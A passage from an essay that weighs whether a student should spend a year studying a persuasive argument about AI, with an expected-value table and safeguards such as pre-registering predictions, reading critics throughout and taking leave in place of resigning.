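| No precautions | 80% | 60% | −8.2 |
| Warning that cuts both rates by 28% | 58% | 43% | −5.9 |
| Refusing to study | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguard that mainly stops unsound persuasion | 70% | 10% | +0.9 |

General suspicion makes a bad study less harmful but can't make it worth doing. By the same calculation, suspicion would reduce the value of the better study, with rates of 80 and 10 percent, from 1.3 to about 0.9. The study is worthwhile only if *u* is less than about a fifth of *s*, so the student needs safeguards that reduce *u* much more than *s*.

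### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is for the student to write down beforehand what would count against the argument and how strong a case they expect its supporters to make. This is meant to lower *u*. Readers of one-sided books go wrong by forgetting what they should have expected, and the student can avoid this by rereading the note. If the case turns out to be about as good as they predicted, it should hardly move them. The note can also lower *s*, because a beginner may list the wrong tests and might rightly learn better ones from the study. The student should be free to revise the list, but should record their reasons before they know which side the new test will favor.

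Reading the best critics at every stage is also meant to lower *u*. The timing matters because critics who gave up early may have no answer to later arguments, and a student who saves all the criticism for the end will read much of it as a convert. But critics can mislead too, so *s* may also fall. The student could borrow Alexander's test and read the most persuasive defenders of several incompatible views about AI. If each defender convinces the student in turn, the student has learned that *u* is high.

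A break of a month or two from the community should weaken beliefs that depend on company and repetition, much as most of GPT-4o's effect on people's political views faded within a month. But people also forget good arguments, so losing confidence during the break doesn't show that the confidence was unjustified. The student should reread the main arguments alone before deciding how confident to be.

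Talking to people who studied the subject and weren't convinced is most useful before the year begins. It may not change *s* or *u*, but it improves the student's estimate of them, which helps the student decide whether to start. Why these people remained unconvinced matters more than how many of them there are. The student can learn more from someone who understood the whole case and rejected a particular step than from someone who lost interest early on.

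These safeguards can be imperfect if the student can limit the harm from a mistaken move. Suppose they could take leave from their present job instead of resigning, and so would lose 3 units rather than 20 if the move were a mistake. Even the study with rates of 80 and 60 percent would then have an expected value of 0.05 × 0.80 × 80 − 0.95 × 0.60 × 3, or about 1.5. But the loss stays this small only if they go back when the argument turns out to be unsound, and a convert may not notice that it has. They could agree in advance to let a friend who hasn't taken part in the study judge whether they should return.
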